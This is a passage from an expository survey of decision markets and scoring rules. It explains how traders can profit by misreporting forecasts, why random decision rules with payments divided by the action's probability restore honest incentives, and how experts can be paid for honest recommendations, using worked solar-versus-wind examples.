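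This safer option isn't always profitable. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who must hire one of two developers. Market prices put A's chance of finishing on time at 60 per cent and B's at 80 per cent, while a trader believes the chances are 70 and 80 per cent. Under the quadratic rule, the trader's expected loss from raising A's price from 70 to 80 per cent would cancel the expected gain from raising it from 60 to 70. To profit, the trader must also lower B's price and hope that nobody corrects it before the market closes. The full gain requires lowering B's price to below 70 per cent.

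### The general result

Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem arises with every scoring rule under the max decision rule. At some prices and true chances, a trader gains by exaggerating a worse action's chance of success. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, cite the result as an example of why it is hard to base decisions on market prices.

Suppose that solar's price is correct and wind's is much too low. A trader who corrected wind's price would earn a definite amount if the company chose wind. To make the company choose it, the trader must raise wind's price beyond its true chance, to just above solar's price. The cost of this exaggeration falls towards zero as the two true chances get closer, but the gain from correcting the original error doesn't, so the gain exceeds the cost when the chances are close enough.

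The theorem doesn't mean that a trader can always profit from lying. With the simple market maker in the example, exaggerating wind's chance pays only if wind's price starts further below wind's true chance than solar's true chance is above wind's. If wind's price had started at 0.71, the trader would have earned less by correcting it to 0.75 than they would have lost by raising it further to 0.8.

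### Pricing rules that limit the damage

Othman and Sandholm could not rule out manipulation, so they looked for market makers that would limit its effect on the decision. Suppose solar's price is correct and the trader raises wind's price above it. The trader profits exactly when wind's true chance is higher than the average price paid while raising it. A market maker can therefore protect the company by keeping this average close to the final price.

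The logarithmic market scoring rule is very vulnerable to this manipulation because it sells many tickets while the price is close to zero. Suppose solar has a 0.8 chance of success and is priced at 0.8, while wind has a 0.3 chance but is priced at 0.01. Raising wind's price to 0.8 takes about six tickets, at an average price of 0.27. Each ticket is worth 0.30, so the trader expects a profit of about 0.2. The company then chooses wind instead of solar, and its chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.3.

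If wind's price starts even lower, the average can be as close to zero as one likes. Othman and Sandholm conclude that logarithmic market makers have no worst-case bound on the damage. An action with a 0.1 chance could displace one with a 0.9 chance, although the worse action's price would have to start below one in a billion. The limit on the principal's payments to traders still applies, but it doesn't limit the harm from choosing the wrong action. Raising the stakes doesn't help either, because it multiplies the trader's gains and losses by the same factor.

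The market maker can limit how much worse the chosen action is by selling few tickets at low prices and many at high prices. In one family of pricing rules, the price is the nth root of the number of tickets sold. A trader who raises the price from zero to any level then pays an average of n/(n + 1) of that level per ticket. The trader can therefore profit from exaggerating only if the worse action is at least n/(n + 1) times as likely to succeed as the better one. The simple market maker in the example has n = 1, which guarantees the company at least half the best available chance of success. With n = 9, the guarantee rises to 90 per cent.

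Another family of pricing rules limits the difference between the two chances instead of their ratio. After selling s tickets, the market maker sets the price at ln(1 + ks)/k, a formula unrelated to the logarithmic scoring rule. The average price is always less than 1/k below the final price. With k = 10, a trader can't profit by exaggerating an action's chance of success if that chance is more than 0.1 below the best action's.

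| Best available chance | Guaranteed chance, if at least 90% of the best | Guaranteed chance, if at most 0.1 below the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |

The bound on the ratio is more useful when every action is unlikely to succeed. But these guarantees weaken the incentive to correct low prices. With n = 9, a trader who raises the price from 0.8 to 0.9 buys about 500,000 times as many tickets as one who raises it from 0.1 to 0.2, so traders have little reason to study actions with low prices.

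The guarantees also hold only if the better action has the correct price. But the last trader can push that price down, which costs nothing if the company then takes a different action.

### Two other contracts

Othman and Sandholm also considered two designs that don't cancel any trades. The first is a single market with a ticket for every combination of action and outcome. One ticket pays $1 if the company chooses solar and succeeds, another pays $1 if it chooses solar and fails, and two more do the same for wind. To estimate solar's chance of success, the company divides the price of the first ticket by the combined price of the two solar tickets. Hanson had suggested a similar calculation in 1996 as an alternative to refunds.

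This design also has poor incentives, because traders are now betting on the company's choice as well as on the outcome. Suppose the prices imply a 90 per cent chance that the company will choose solar. The two wind tickets together cost 10 cents, and if the company chooses wind, one of them will pay $1 whether wind succeeds or fails. A trader can buy equal numbers of both, then distort the forecasts just enough to make the company choose wind. The trader doesn't need to know anything about energy, and the profit is largest when the choice is most surprising. Even without this manipulation, both wind tickets become nearly worthless once traders are sure the company will choose solar, and their prices then provide little information about wind.

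The second design uses a single ticket that pays $1 if the company succeeds, whichever action it takes. Nobody can profit from a refund or from a bet on the choice, but Othman and Sandholm found that this design can stop people from trading at all.

For example, suppose the ticket costs 0.50, and the company will build solar if the price stays at or above 0.50 and wind otherwise. A trader knows that solar has a 0.25 chance of success and wind a 0.75 chance. If the trader sells tickets, the price falls and the company switches to wind, so the trader has sold tickets worth 0.75 for less than 0.50. If the trader buys tickets, the company stays with solar, so the trader has paid more than 0.50 for tickets worth 0.25. The trader does best to do nothing, and the company builds solar.

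The obstacle here is that a trader's own purchase or sale changes what the ticket is worth. Suspicion of better-informed traders is not the obstacle, since the market maker will trade with anyone.

### How much depends on the last trader and the max decision rule

In the example by Chen and colleagues, the trader who understates wind must trade last, or at least avoid being corrected. Exaggeration is less vulnerable to correction, but the argument that nobody will correct it assumes that later traders know the same things. A later trader who learns something new about solar or wind may profit from correcting a price.

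Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated a market in which traders with different information forecast the quality of two urns. Each urn was either good, with two-thirds red balls, or bad, with one-third. Each trader drew one ball, reported the chance that each urn was good, and gradually adjusted its reporting strategy to earn a higher score. The market chose the urn with the higher final forecast.

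A trader working alone usually learned to report honestly, even though lying would have earned more. In some runs, it learned to understate the other urn's chances after drawing a red ball. Wang and Pfeiffer attribute the frequent honesty to the learning method, which improves a strategy in small steps, whereas understating the other urn's chances earns more only if the lie is large enough to change the choice. Their result is therefore weak evidence that people would be honest in the same position.

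With three traders, the first learned to overstate the chances of both urns and the other two learned to correct the forecasts. The final forecasts were accurate, but the first trader earned much more than the others. A trader who moves first might exaggerate because the market will score only the action that later looks better. Suppose each of two actions has a 0.5 chance of success on present information, but later traders will discover whether each one's chance is 0.7 or 0.3. If these possibilities are equally likely and independent, at least one action will have a 0.7 chance three-quarters of the time, so the action the company takes will succeed with probability 0.6. A first trader who raises both prices from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore expects to gain 0.02 under the quadratic rule.

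The first trader, as well as the last, can thus profit by misreporting, though this needn't harm the decision if later traders recognise the exaggeration. People may also find manipulation harder when others are trading. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) reports an online experiment that detected some manipulation by lone traders but none after a second trader was added.

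The max decision rule matters less. Suppose the company chose wind only if its price was at least 0.1 above solar's. In the example of 0.8 and 0.75, the trader would have to raise wind's price to 0.9, which would increase the loss on the last tickets from 0.001 to 0.011. The expected profit would still be 0.14, and the company would still take the worse action.

Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the impossibility result to every decision rule without full support, meaning any rule that sometimes gives an action no chance of being chosen. They require honesty to be the best strategy for each trade considered separately, whatever the final forecasts are. If those forecasts lead the decision rule to give wind no chance, the earlier argument about two forecasters who disagree only about wind applies, and no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for both. This proves that the market can't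 reward honesty about every action, but not that every such decision rule leads to bad choices.

Choosing at random doesn't by itself remove the incentive to lie. If the company took the higher-priced action 90 per cent of the time and the other action 10 per cent, the honest trader in Othman and Sandholm's example would expect to earn 0.1 × 0.151 = 0.015. A trader who raised wind's price above solar's would still expect to earn 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. Chen, Kash and colleagues therefore proposed combining random decisions with larger payments when the company takes an action it was unlikely to choose.

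## 2011–2014: honest forecasts of every action require random decisions

Othman and Sandholm left open whether a principal who chooses partly at random could reward honest forecasts of every action. Chen and Kash showed in 2011 that this is possible with a single forecaster, and Chen and colleagues extended the result to markets later that year. The principal must give every action some chance of being chosen, and must pay more for forecasts about an action it was unlikely to take.

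### Dividing the payment by the probability of the action

The construction works with any strictly proper scoring rule s, such as the quadratic rule. After the market closes, the company applies its decision rule to the final forecasts and obtains a probability d(a) of taking each action a. It draws an action with these probabilities, observes the outcome o and gives every forecast P in the market the score

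S = s(P(a), o) / d(a)

where P(a) is the row of the forecast table for the action it took. Each trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced, as in any market scoring rule.

The company takes action a with probability d(a), and when it does, it divides the payment by d(a). The probability therefore cancels:

expected payment = Σ d(a) × [expected score of row a] / d(a) = Σ [expected score of row a]

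The sum covers all the actions and equals the payment the trader would expect from separate prediction markets on solar and wind if the company were certain to build both. Changing the company's choice no longer changes the expected payment, and the trader expects to earn the most by reporting each row honestly.

In Othman and Sandholm's market example, solar's price is correct at 0.8, while wind has a price of 0.2 and a true chance of 0.75. Suppose the company takes the lower-priced action 10 per cent of the time. Without dividing by the probability of the action taken, a trader expects to earn 0.015 from correcting wind's price and 0.135 from pushing it above solar's. With the division, the correction earns 0.1 × 0.151/0.1 = 0.151, and the exaggeration earns 0.9 × 0.150/0.9 = 0.150. Exaggerating now earns slightly less than correcting because the last few tickets cost more than they are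 worth, and making the company more likely to choose wind no longer raises the trader's expected profit.

Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the mark by that chance. A student's expected mark is then the same as if the assistant had marked the whole exam.

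### Why every action needs a chance

Conversely, no payment rule can reward strict honesty in a market if the decision rule ever gives an action zero probability. The proof depends on how Chen and colleagues define strict honesty when other people may trade later. They make no assumption about how traders respond to each other, so they require an honest report to have a higher expected payment than any false one, whatever final forecasts follow either report.

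Suppose the market ends with forecasts that lead the company to rule out wind. The company can score only the solar row. Two traders who disagree only about wind then expect the same payment from any given report, so honesty can't be strictly best for both, as with the two forecasters in Othman and Sandholm's proof.

The argument rules out more decision rules in a market than it does for a single forecaster, because the final forecasts needn't be the trader's own. In a market, it excludes every rule without full support, including those that are random most of the time. For example, the company can't use a rule that draws at random when the prices are close but always takes solar when solar is far ahead. Since the division works for every rule with full support, a decision rule has a strictly proper payment rule for markets if and only if it has full support.

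The theorem also assumes that traders' reports are public, and it requires honesty to be best even for a trader who knows how the market will end. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a design in which people report simultaneously, so each is unsure what the others will say and thinks any decision is still possible. Under certain conditions on what people know, this uncertainty replaces the random draw, and a fixed rule can determine the decision from the reports.

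### Randomness is not enough without the division

A small risk of being caught is not always enough to keep a forecaster honest, as the example of a single forecaster with chances of 0.5 for solar and 0.25 for wind shows. The company uses the same base-10 logarithmic score as before, but it takes the action with the lower forecast 1 per cent of the time. The forecaster can tell the truth or report solar's chance as just under 0.25, the smallest lie that makes the company favour wind.

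| Report | Expected score if the company takes solar | Expected score if it takes wind | Expected payment without division | Expected payment with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.45 |
| Solar understated | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.39 |

Without the division, the company tests the false solar forecast only once in a hundred times, so the lie barely lowers the forecaster's expected score, and the other 99 times the forecaster gets the higher score for wind. The company would have to take the lower-ranked action about 32 per cent of the time to make this lie unprofitable. With the division, both forecasts count in full whichever action the company favours, so the false solar forecast lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.06 and steering the company's choice gains nothing.

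The division also raises the forecaster's expected payment from 0.70 to 1.45, because the company now pays for two accurate forecasts instead of one. The company can reduce the bill by multiplying all the payments by a smaller constant, but this also reduces the reward for honesty.

### The full characterisation

Dividing an ordinary score is the simplest solution, but not the only one. The theorem in the 2014 article states that a payment rule is strictly proper in the market sense exactly when the decision rule has full support and there is a strictly convex function G for which

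S(d, a, P, o) = G(P) − G′(P):P + G′(P)(a, o) / d(a)

Each term has a counterpart in the theorem for ordinary scoring rules:

- G(P) is the honest expected score, which now depends on the whole forecast table and not on a single row.
- G′(P) is the slope of G at P. It is a table with one entry for each combination of action and outcome. The colon means multiplying the matching entries of two tables and adding up the products.
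- G′(P)(a, o) is the entry for the action that the company took and the outcome that followed. Only this term depends on what happened, and the formula divides only this term by the action's probability.

If a forecaster believes Q, the probabilities cancel again and the expected payment is G(P) + (Q − P):G′(P). This is the height at Q of the tangent to G at P, so the rest of the proof follows the one for ordinary scoring rules.

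Suppose G is the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. The payment is then 2P(a, o)/d(a) minus that sum. A forecaster who reports 0.5 for solar and 0.25 for wind, when the company will take wind 10 per cent of the time, faces these payments:

| Action and outcome | Quadratic score divided by d(a) | Payment from the general formula |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, success or failure | 0.56 | −0.01 |
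| Wind, success | −1.25 | 3.88 |
| Wind, failure | 8.75 | 13.88 |

An honest report has an expected value of 1.125 under both schedules, and a given false report lowers that value by the same amount under each. But the forecaster might have to pay 1.25 under the first schedule and almost nothing under the second. The principal therefore has some freedom to shift payments between outcomes, but can't avoid making them more sensitive to the outcome of an unlikely action, because the slope for that action always has a small divisor.

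*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) applies the same geometry beyond decisions. It derives Chen and Kash's theorem for a single forecaster as a special case of a general result about truthful reporting.

### A single forecaster and the actions a report rules out

With a single forecaster, the report is also the final forecast, so a slightly weaker condition than full support is enough. In Chen and Kash's theorem, the payment has the form given above, but the forecaster's own report determines the action probabilities. If a report rules out an action, the slope of G must be zero for every outcome of that action.

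Their example is a company that takes each action with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. With forecasts of x and y for two actions, it pays 2(x + y) − x² − y² after a success and −x² − y² after a failure. If a forecaster honestly reports 0.5 for solar and 0.25 for the other action, the company takes solar two-thirds of the time and the forecaster expects to be paid 0.3125. Reporting 0.2 for solar instead lowers the expected payment to 0.2225. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 error. In general, misreporting lowers the expected payment by the sum of the squared errors in the two forecasts.

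If the forecaster reports that wind has no chance of success, this company never chooses wind, so its decision rule lacks full support, but honesty is still strictly best. A forecaster who believes that solar has a 0.5 chance and wind a 0.1 chance expects 0.26 from reporting those chances, but only 0.25 from reporting zero for wind. The argument about two people who disagree only about wind doesn't apply, because it works only if two different wind forecasts both rule wind out, and here only a forecast of zero does.

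The 2014 article proves that such exceptions are rare. The forecasts that rule out an action are nowhere dense, which means that every region of possible forecasts, however small, contains a smaller region with none of them. A tiny change to such a forecast can therefore give every action a chance again. If forecasts that rule out wind came arbitrarily close to every point in some region, the condition on the slope would make G flat in the direction of the wind forecast across that region, so G would not be strictly convex. This means a company can't have a policy of never taking an action whose forecast is below 5 per cent. Chen and colleagues doubt that the exception has much practical use.

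It also fails in a market. Suppose the prices are 0.8 for solar and 0.7 for wind, and the last trader agrees with both. Chen and Kash show that, under the proportional rule and its payments, this trader does best to change both prices to 0.75. The trader is paid the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Making the prices equal slightly lowers the chance of success, from 0.753 to 0.75, and because the old forecast scores higher after a success than after a failure, its expected score falls by 0.010. The false report costs the trader only 0.005, so the trader expects to gain 0.005 by replacing correct prices with ones that don't show which action is better. A later trader with the same beliefs would leave them unchanged.

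This happens because the payment for the old forecast uses the probabilities it would have produced, but the company draws the action with different ones. Chen and Kash's 2011 paper left open whether any random decision rule would give market traders good incentives. Scoring every forecast, old and new, with the final probabilities solved the problem.

### Several traders and what they know

Strict properness guarantees honesty only from myopic traders. A trader who can trade again may still bluff, and the expected gain from bluffing is the same as in separate prediction markets because the expected payments are the same.

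The match is useful because economists already have results on when prediction markets pool their traders' information. Chen and colleagues explain that these results carry over if each trader's information about one action is unrelated to the prospects of the other actions. Under that condition, myopic traders who learn from each other's reports reveal all their information. Forward-looking traders also do so as the number of trading rounds grows without limit, in every equilibrium of the kind game theorists usually study in such markets.

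If information bears on several actions, the company can't treat its decision market as a set of unrelated markets. For example, a trader who has learned something about future electricity prices knows something about both solar and wind. The trader might distort solar's price to mislead people about wind, then profit from correcting wind's price. Chen and Kash mention earlier work by Dimitrov and Sami on this kind of manipulation between related prediction markets. The 2014 article leaves open when decision markets pool such information, and this case probably covers most real choices, since alternatives usually depend on some of the same facts. Ruberry, who co-wrote the article, says in the 2013 thesis *Prediction Markets* that it is unclear whether strictly proper decision markets will pool information at all.

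The theory thus removes the incentive that the decision itself creates, but it doesn't show that the final prices will be right. It also takes traders' beliefs as given and leaves out what they would spend on research to improve them.

### The price of a random draw

In Chen and colleagues' energy market, the last trader agrees with wind's price of 2/5 but thinks solar's should be 1/3 instead of 2/3. Suppose the trader reports this honestly, and the company then chooses at random, with a 99 per cent chance of taking wind and a 1 per cent chance of taking solar. If the trader is right, the company's chance of a profit is 0.3993, about 0.0007 less than the 0.4 it would have if it always took wind.

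Under the quadratic rule, a trader who corrects solar's price loses 0.67 if solar makes a profit and earns 0.67 if it makes a loss. Dividing by 0.01 raises both amounts to 67. The expected gain is still 0.22, but the trader receives nothing 99 times out of 100.

| Chance that the company takes solar | Expected reduction in the chance of a profit | Trader's gain or loss if it takes solar | Standard deviation of the trader's payment |
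|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0067 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.0007 | 67 | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.00007 | 667 | 21 |

Making the worse action ten times less likely cuts the expected harm from choosing it by a factor of ten, but also multiplies the possible payment by ten. If the company scaled the payments down so that nobody could lose more than 0.67, the trader's expected gain with a 1 per cent chance of solar would be only 0.002, which hardly justifies researching solar.

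The company would have to pay the trader's gain, which could be 67. Chen and colleagues conclude in their 2011 paper that the company's worst-case payment has no limit if the decision rule can bring an action's probability arbitrarily close to zero. They propose starting from a budget. For each action, the company works out the most it could owe before dividing by the action's probability, then divides that amount by the budget to get the action's minimum probability. It gives the remaining probability to the action it prefers. In the energy market, it could owe 0.67 for the correction to solar, so a budget of 10 requires a 6.7 per cent chance of solar and a budget of 100 requires 0.67 per cent. An action whose price nobody has changed still needs some small chance. If the minimum probabilities add up to more than one, the company can't afford the market.

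This is the best a risk-neutral company can do for a given payment rule, because the expected payment doesn't depend on the probabilities. The company can therefore set them purely to favour the better action, within its budget.

Large payments also make trading awkward. People in betting markets are used to tickets that pay $1, but a ticket on solar would have to pay $100 if the company chose solar with a probability of 1 per cent and $10 if the probability were 10 per cent. Nobody would know which until the market closed. According to the 2011 paper, traders would face either variable payouts or large upfront costs. Later designs address some of these problems with new kinds of securities or forecasts of substitute outcomes. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes such substitutes to avoid random decisions, citing the highly variable rewards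 and the principal's large possible losses.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

The cancellation holds for expected payments, so it makes honest reporting optimal only if traders are risk-neutral. Without risk neutrality, even ordinary scoring rules can fail to reward honesty. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an analyst who believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success. Under their version of the quadratic rule, reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way, which a sufficiently risk-averse analyst will prefer.

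The 2014 article defends risk neutrality as reasonable when the forecaster's reward is fairly small, but it is discussing recommendations, where the payments needn't be divided by anything. Dividing by a small probability makes the payments large and this defence much weaker. The trader who corrects solar's price in effect accepts a bet that will probably be called off. If the company does take solar, the trader has a two-thirds chance of winning 67 units and a one-third chance of losing the same amount. Anyone who would refuse that bet on its own should refuse to make the full correction, however unlikely the company is to take solar. If each unit is worth $1,000, the bet is for about $67,000, compared with $667 in an ordinary prediction market on solar.

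Paying the trader in chances of winning a fixed prize would remove the distortion, as it does for ordinary scoring rules. But the chances must stay between zero and one, so the company would have to scale payments from −67 to 67 to that range. The honest correction would then raise the trader's chance of winning by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### Harmful actions and broken promises

The random draw does little harm in the energy example because solar is only slightly worse than wind. In general, the expected loss is the probability of each inferior action multiplied by how much worse that action is, summed over all the inferior actions. If trading showed that one option had a 50 per cent chance of bankrupting the company, a 1 per cent chance of taking it would mean a 0.5 per cent chance of bankruptcy, which the company would accept only to reward accurate forecasts. The company can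 remove dangerous options from the list before trading starts, since the theorem applies only to the actions on the list. But it can't remove an option because of the market's forecasts, so a strictly proper decision market is unsuitable for finding out whether an action is too dangerous to take.

Chen and colleagues accept that a principal who decides randomly may end up with its least preferred action. They argue that a principal who would otherwise have considered any of the actions can still improve its chances of choosing well. Ruberry calls decision markets "useful, if imperfect" for this reason. The argument is persuasive for a company that makes many similar, moderately important choices, where an occasional poor one does little harm, but less so for a single choice with very high stakes.

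The company must also keep its promise to follow the draw. In the 2011 paper's example of a manager choosing between two developers, the manager must be willing to hire the one the market forecasts to be slower. The paper calls this "simply not credible behavior" and says that a practical decision market will probably need a more credible design. The company also has a financial reason to break its promise. If the draw selects solar, ignoring it would spare the company an investment it expects to be worse and an average payment of 22 to the trader who corrected solar's price.

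The 2014 article makes the commitment somewhat easier, because the company needn't design or announce a decision rule in advance. It can look at the final forecasts, choose any probabilities above zero for the actions and use them to score the traders. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) likewise notes that traders needn't know the rule, provided they trust it to give every action a chance above zero. The company must still take whichever action is drawn, and traders must expect it to.

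Traders would have reason to lie if they expected the company to cheat even occasionally. Suppose they think it will ignore half of the draws that select the lower-priced action. The honest correction to solar's price is then worth 0.11, half as much as before. A trader who instead lowers solar's price to just above wind's keeps solar as the favourite and expects about 0.21. For honesty to be better than this lie, traders must believe that the company will follow at least 96 per cent of such draws. Since the draws rarely select the lower-priced action, a company would need a very long record of decisions to earn that trust. It could let an outside body make the draw and enforce the result, but it would then give up the final decision.

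Random choice also helps to measure what an action causes, but a principal who wants only the best action has little reason to choose randomly. In the second half of the 2014 article, Chen and colleagues therefore ask a single expert to recommend one action instead of forecasting every action. The principal can then take the recommended action with certainty.

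## 2014–2021: paying for a recommendation instead of a forecast of every action

A company that only wants to know which investment to make can ask an expert for a recommendation, follow it and pay the expert a percentage of the profit. Chen and colleagues use this arrangement to introduce their model of recommendations. Suppose the energy company gains $10 million if its investment succeeds and nothing if it fails, and offers the expert 1 per cent. An expert who thinks solar has a 0.5 chance of success and wind a 0.25 chance expects $50,000 from recommending solar and $25,000 from recommending wind, so honest advice pays better.

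Following honest advice is in the company's own interest, so it has no reason to break its promise to do so, whereas it might break a promise to follow a random draw. The company can also keep the stakes low.

But the company learns only which action is best. It doesn't learn whether solar's chance of success is 0.5 or 0.9, which could affect how much it should borrow to build the plant. Researchers therefore study which principals can buy honest advice, and how much else they can learn without giving the expert a reason to recommend the wrong action.

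### Which principals can buy a recommendation

In Chen and colleagues' model, the expert names an action and forecasts its outcome. The principal takes the action and applies a scoring rule S(p, w) to that one forecast. S is a recommendation rule if the expert always does best by naming an action that the principal would choose with the same information. The expert needs to know only how much each outcome pays, not what the principal wants.

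The principal's preferences are a ranking of probability distributions over outcomes. The theorem states that, with at least two actions to choose from, a recommendation rule exists exactly when some convex function G is higher for p than for q whenever the principal strictly prefers p to q. (G must also have a tangent at every point, including the edges.)

If such a function G exists, the principal can use it to build a proper scoring rule with the tangent construction used for ordinary forecasts. An honest expert then expects a score of G(p) from an action whose outcomes have the distribution p, so the expert recommends the action with the highest G. Any action that the principal strictly preferred to the recommended one would have a higher G, so there is no such action.

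For the converse, take any payment rule and let V(p) be the highest payment an expert can expect if the recommended action has the outcome distribution p. V is the maximum of a set of linear functions of p, one for each possible forecast, so it is convex. If no convex function matches the principal's ranking, V doesn't match it either. So for some pair of distributions, the principal prefers the second but V is at least as high for the first. An expert who believes that one action leads to the first distribution and all the others lead to the second loses nothing by recommending the worse action.

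A principal who wants the highest expected profit passes this test, because expected profit is a linear function of the probabilities and every linear function is convex. A broadcaster that wants to show the most evenly balanced football match fails it, because it prefers a match in which the home team's chance of winning is 0.5 to one in which it is 0.3 or 0.7. A convex function can't be higher at 0.5 than at both 0.3 and 0.7, so no payment based on the result of the match can guarantee honest advice.

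The theorem also explains why the expert can recommend a single action rather than a lottery between actions. When G is convex, a mixture of two distributions never scores higher than the better of the two, so the principal never strictly prefers a lottery to the best single action.

### Why a reward for accuracy can spoil the advice

Oesterheld and Conitzer, computer scientists at Duke University, studied a principal who maximises expected utility and wants a forecast as well as a recommendation. In their rules, the payment depends only on the forecast for the recommended action and what happens after the principal takes it. They call these "decision scoring rules", a name that Chen and colleagues had used for a broader class in which the payment can also depend on the probability that the principal takes each action.

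The quadratic rule, the obvious candidate, fails in their earlier example, where the best action has m equally likely outcomes and a bad action has one certain outcome. An honest forecast scores 2/m − m × (1/m)² = 1/m for the best action and 2 − 1 = 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad action.

Adding a share of the profit helps, but not completely. Suppose solar is equally likely to earn $0, $5 million or $10 million, and the company pays 1 per cent of the profit plus $1,000 times the quadratic score. The following table gives the honest expert's expected payment from solar and from three possible versions of wind:

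| Recommended action | Expected profit | Expected share | Expected accuracy payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | $5,000,000 | $50,000 | $333 | $50,333 |
| Wind, certain to earn nothing | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Wind, certain to earn $5 million | $5,000,000 | $50,000 | $1,000 | $51,000 |
| Wind, 99% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | $4,950,000 | $49,500 | $980 | $50,480 |

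The share outweighs the accuracy payment when wind is certain to earn nothing. But in the last row, the expert recommends wind even though solar would earn the company $50,000 more on average. A larger share or a smaller accuracy payment would fix this case, but not one where the two expected profits were even closer.

With three outcomes, steering can raise the accuracy payment by at most $667, so the expert will never sacrifice more than about $67,000 of the company's expected profit to get it. A company might accept errors of this size, but Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem concerns a principal who wants the recommendation to be right in every case.

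### Only the expected utility can be strictly elicited

For such a principal, a proper rule can strictly reward honesty about the best action and its expected utility, but about nothing else in the forecast of the outcome. For example, the company can't strictly reward the expert for being honest about how widely the profit might vary or about the probability of earning nothing. The result holds whenever the expected utility lies strictly between the utilities of the worst and best possible outcomes.

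The first half of the proof shows that two actions with the same expected utility must pay an honest expert the same. Suppose a rule paid more for a certain $5 million than for an even gamble between $0 and $10 million. Raising the gamble's chance of $10 million very slightly would make it the better action. But an honest expert's expected payment is a convex function of the probabilities, so it is continuous here, and after a small enough increase the certain $5 million would still pay more. The expert would then recommend the worse action. If the gamble paid more instead, making it slightly worse would produce the same contradiction. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare every other distribution with a gamble between the worst and best outcomes in this way.

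The second half shows that the expert can misreport the distribution without lowering the expected payment. Suppose wind is certain to earn $5 million, but the expert forecasts a 1/4 chance of $0, a 1/2 chance of $5 million and a 1/4 chance of $10 million. This forecast is an equal mixture of the truth and the even gamble. Honesty has the same expected payment for every distribution with an expected profit of $5 million. Let k be that payment. If the mixture were true, reporting it would earn k in expectation. This is the average of the report's expected payments when wind is certain to make $5 million and when wind is the gamble. Neither payment can exceed k, because honesty earns k in both cases and the rule is proper. Both must therefore equal k, so the expert expects the same payment from the false forecast as from the true one.

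Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the argument depends on payments being ordinary numbers. An expert who maximised the payment first and cared about accuracy only as a tie-breaker could give an honest forecast of the whole distribution. Money can't create this order of priorities, because any payment for accuracy large enough to matter to the expert can outweigh a small enough difference in the share of the profit.

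The principal may also have private information, such as a confidential survey of a wind farm site. In the model, the principal asks the expert what to do after each possible survey result and how likely each result is. The principal can use any strictly proper scoring rule to reward an honest forecast of the survey result, because the recommendation doesn't change that result.

### Every proper rule gives or sells shares

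Since the expert's forecast matters only through its expected utility, the expert might as well report that single number. Write m for the report and y for the utility that the principal actually obtains. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some extreme cases, every proper rule has the form

payment = (number of shares) × y − (price of those shares)

where the number of shares depends on m and is never negative. A share here is a claim to $1 for each unit of the principal's utility.

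The payment has to rise in a straight line with y because otherwise the expert's attitude to risk would differ from the principal's. Suppose the company paid a bonus of 1 per cent of any profit above $5 million. A certain profit of $6 million would earn the expert $10,000, while an even gamble between $0 and $10 million would earn $25,000 on average. The expert would recommend the gamble, although its expected profit is $1 million lower. A negative number of shares would be worse, because the expert would then want the principal to do badly.

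The complete characterisation resembles the theorem for ordinary scoring rules, but with a single number in place of a probability distribution. If the principal has no private information, a rule is proper exactly when

payment = F(m) + F′(m)(y − m)

for some convex function F that never falls as m rises. The slope F′(m) is the number of shares, and F(m) is what an honest expert expects to earn. If the slope is positive, the expert has a strict incentive to recommend the best action. If F is also strictly convex, the expert has a strict incentive to be honest about the expected utility.

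The same rule can work as a price list. The principal may first give the expert some shares. The principal then offers more at rising prices, and the expert buys until the next share costs as much as it is worth. The principal can therefore infer the expected utility from the number of shares the expert buys. The total price must depend only on that number, since an expert who saw two prices for the same quantity would always pay the lower one.

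Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule from 2010 is a price list of this kind. Let y be 1 if the action succeeds and 0 if it fails. The payments of 1 − (1 − p)² for success and −p² for failure then become

2py − p²

so an expert who reports p buys 2p shares for p². The price of the next share starts at zero and rises to half the number of shares already bought. If the expert believes solar has a 0.5 chance of success, the price reaches 0.5 after one share. That share cost 0.25 in total and is worth 0.5, which leaves the expected payment of 0.25 calculated earlier. An expert who exaggerated and reported 0.7 would buy another 0.4 shares for 0.24, although they are worth only 0.20.

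Other price lists give the company more or less information:

| Offer | Shares held if the best action has a 0.25 chance | Shares held if it has a 0.5 chance | What the company learns besides the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One free share | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| One free share and a second for 0.4 | 1 | 2 | Whether its chance exceeds 0.4 |
| 2p shares for p² | 0.5 | 1 | Its chance of success |

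The price list must be the same for every action. If a share in solar cost 0.3 but a share in wind was free, an expert with one share would expect to gain 0.2 from solar and 0.25 from wind, and would recommend wind because its shares were cheaper. A decision market has separate prices for each action, which makes steering profitable there.

The ordinary quadratic rule also gives the expert shares, but sometimes a negative number of them. A forecast of p for the chosen action pays 4p − 2 more after a success than after a failure. An expert who recommends wind and reports a 0.25 chance of success therefore holds −1 share and is paid more if wind fails. The success bonus of 2 that repairs the quadratic rule adds two shares, just enough to keep the expert's holding from ever falling below zero.

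If the company has private information, a share's payoff can depend on it. For example, a share might pay $1 per unit of utility only if the survey of the wind farm site is favourable. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the characterisation to such shares, which they call Arrow-Debreu shares, after the economists' term for a security that pays only if a particular event occurs.

### When the whole distribution is available

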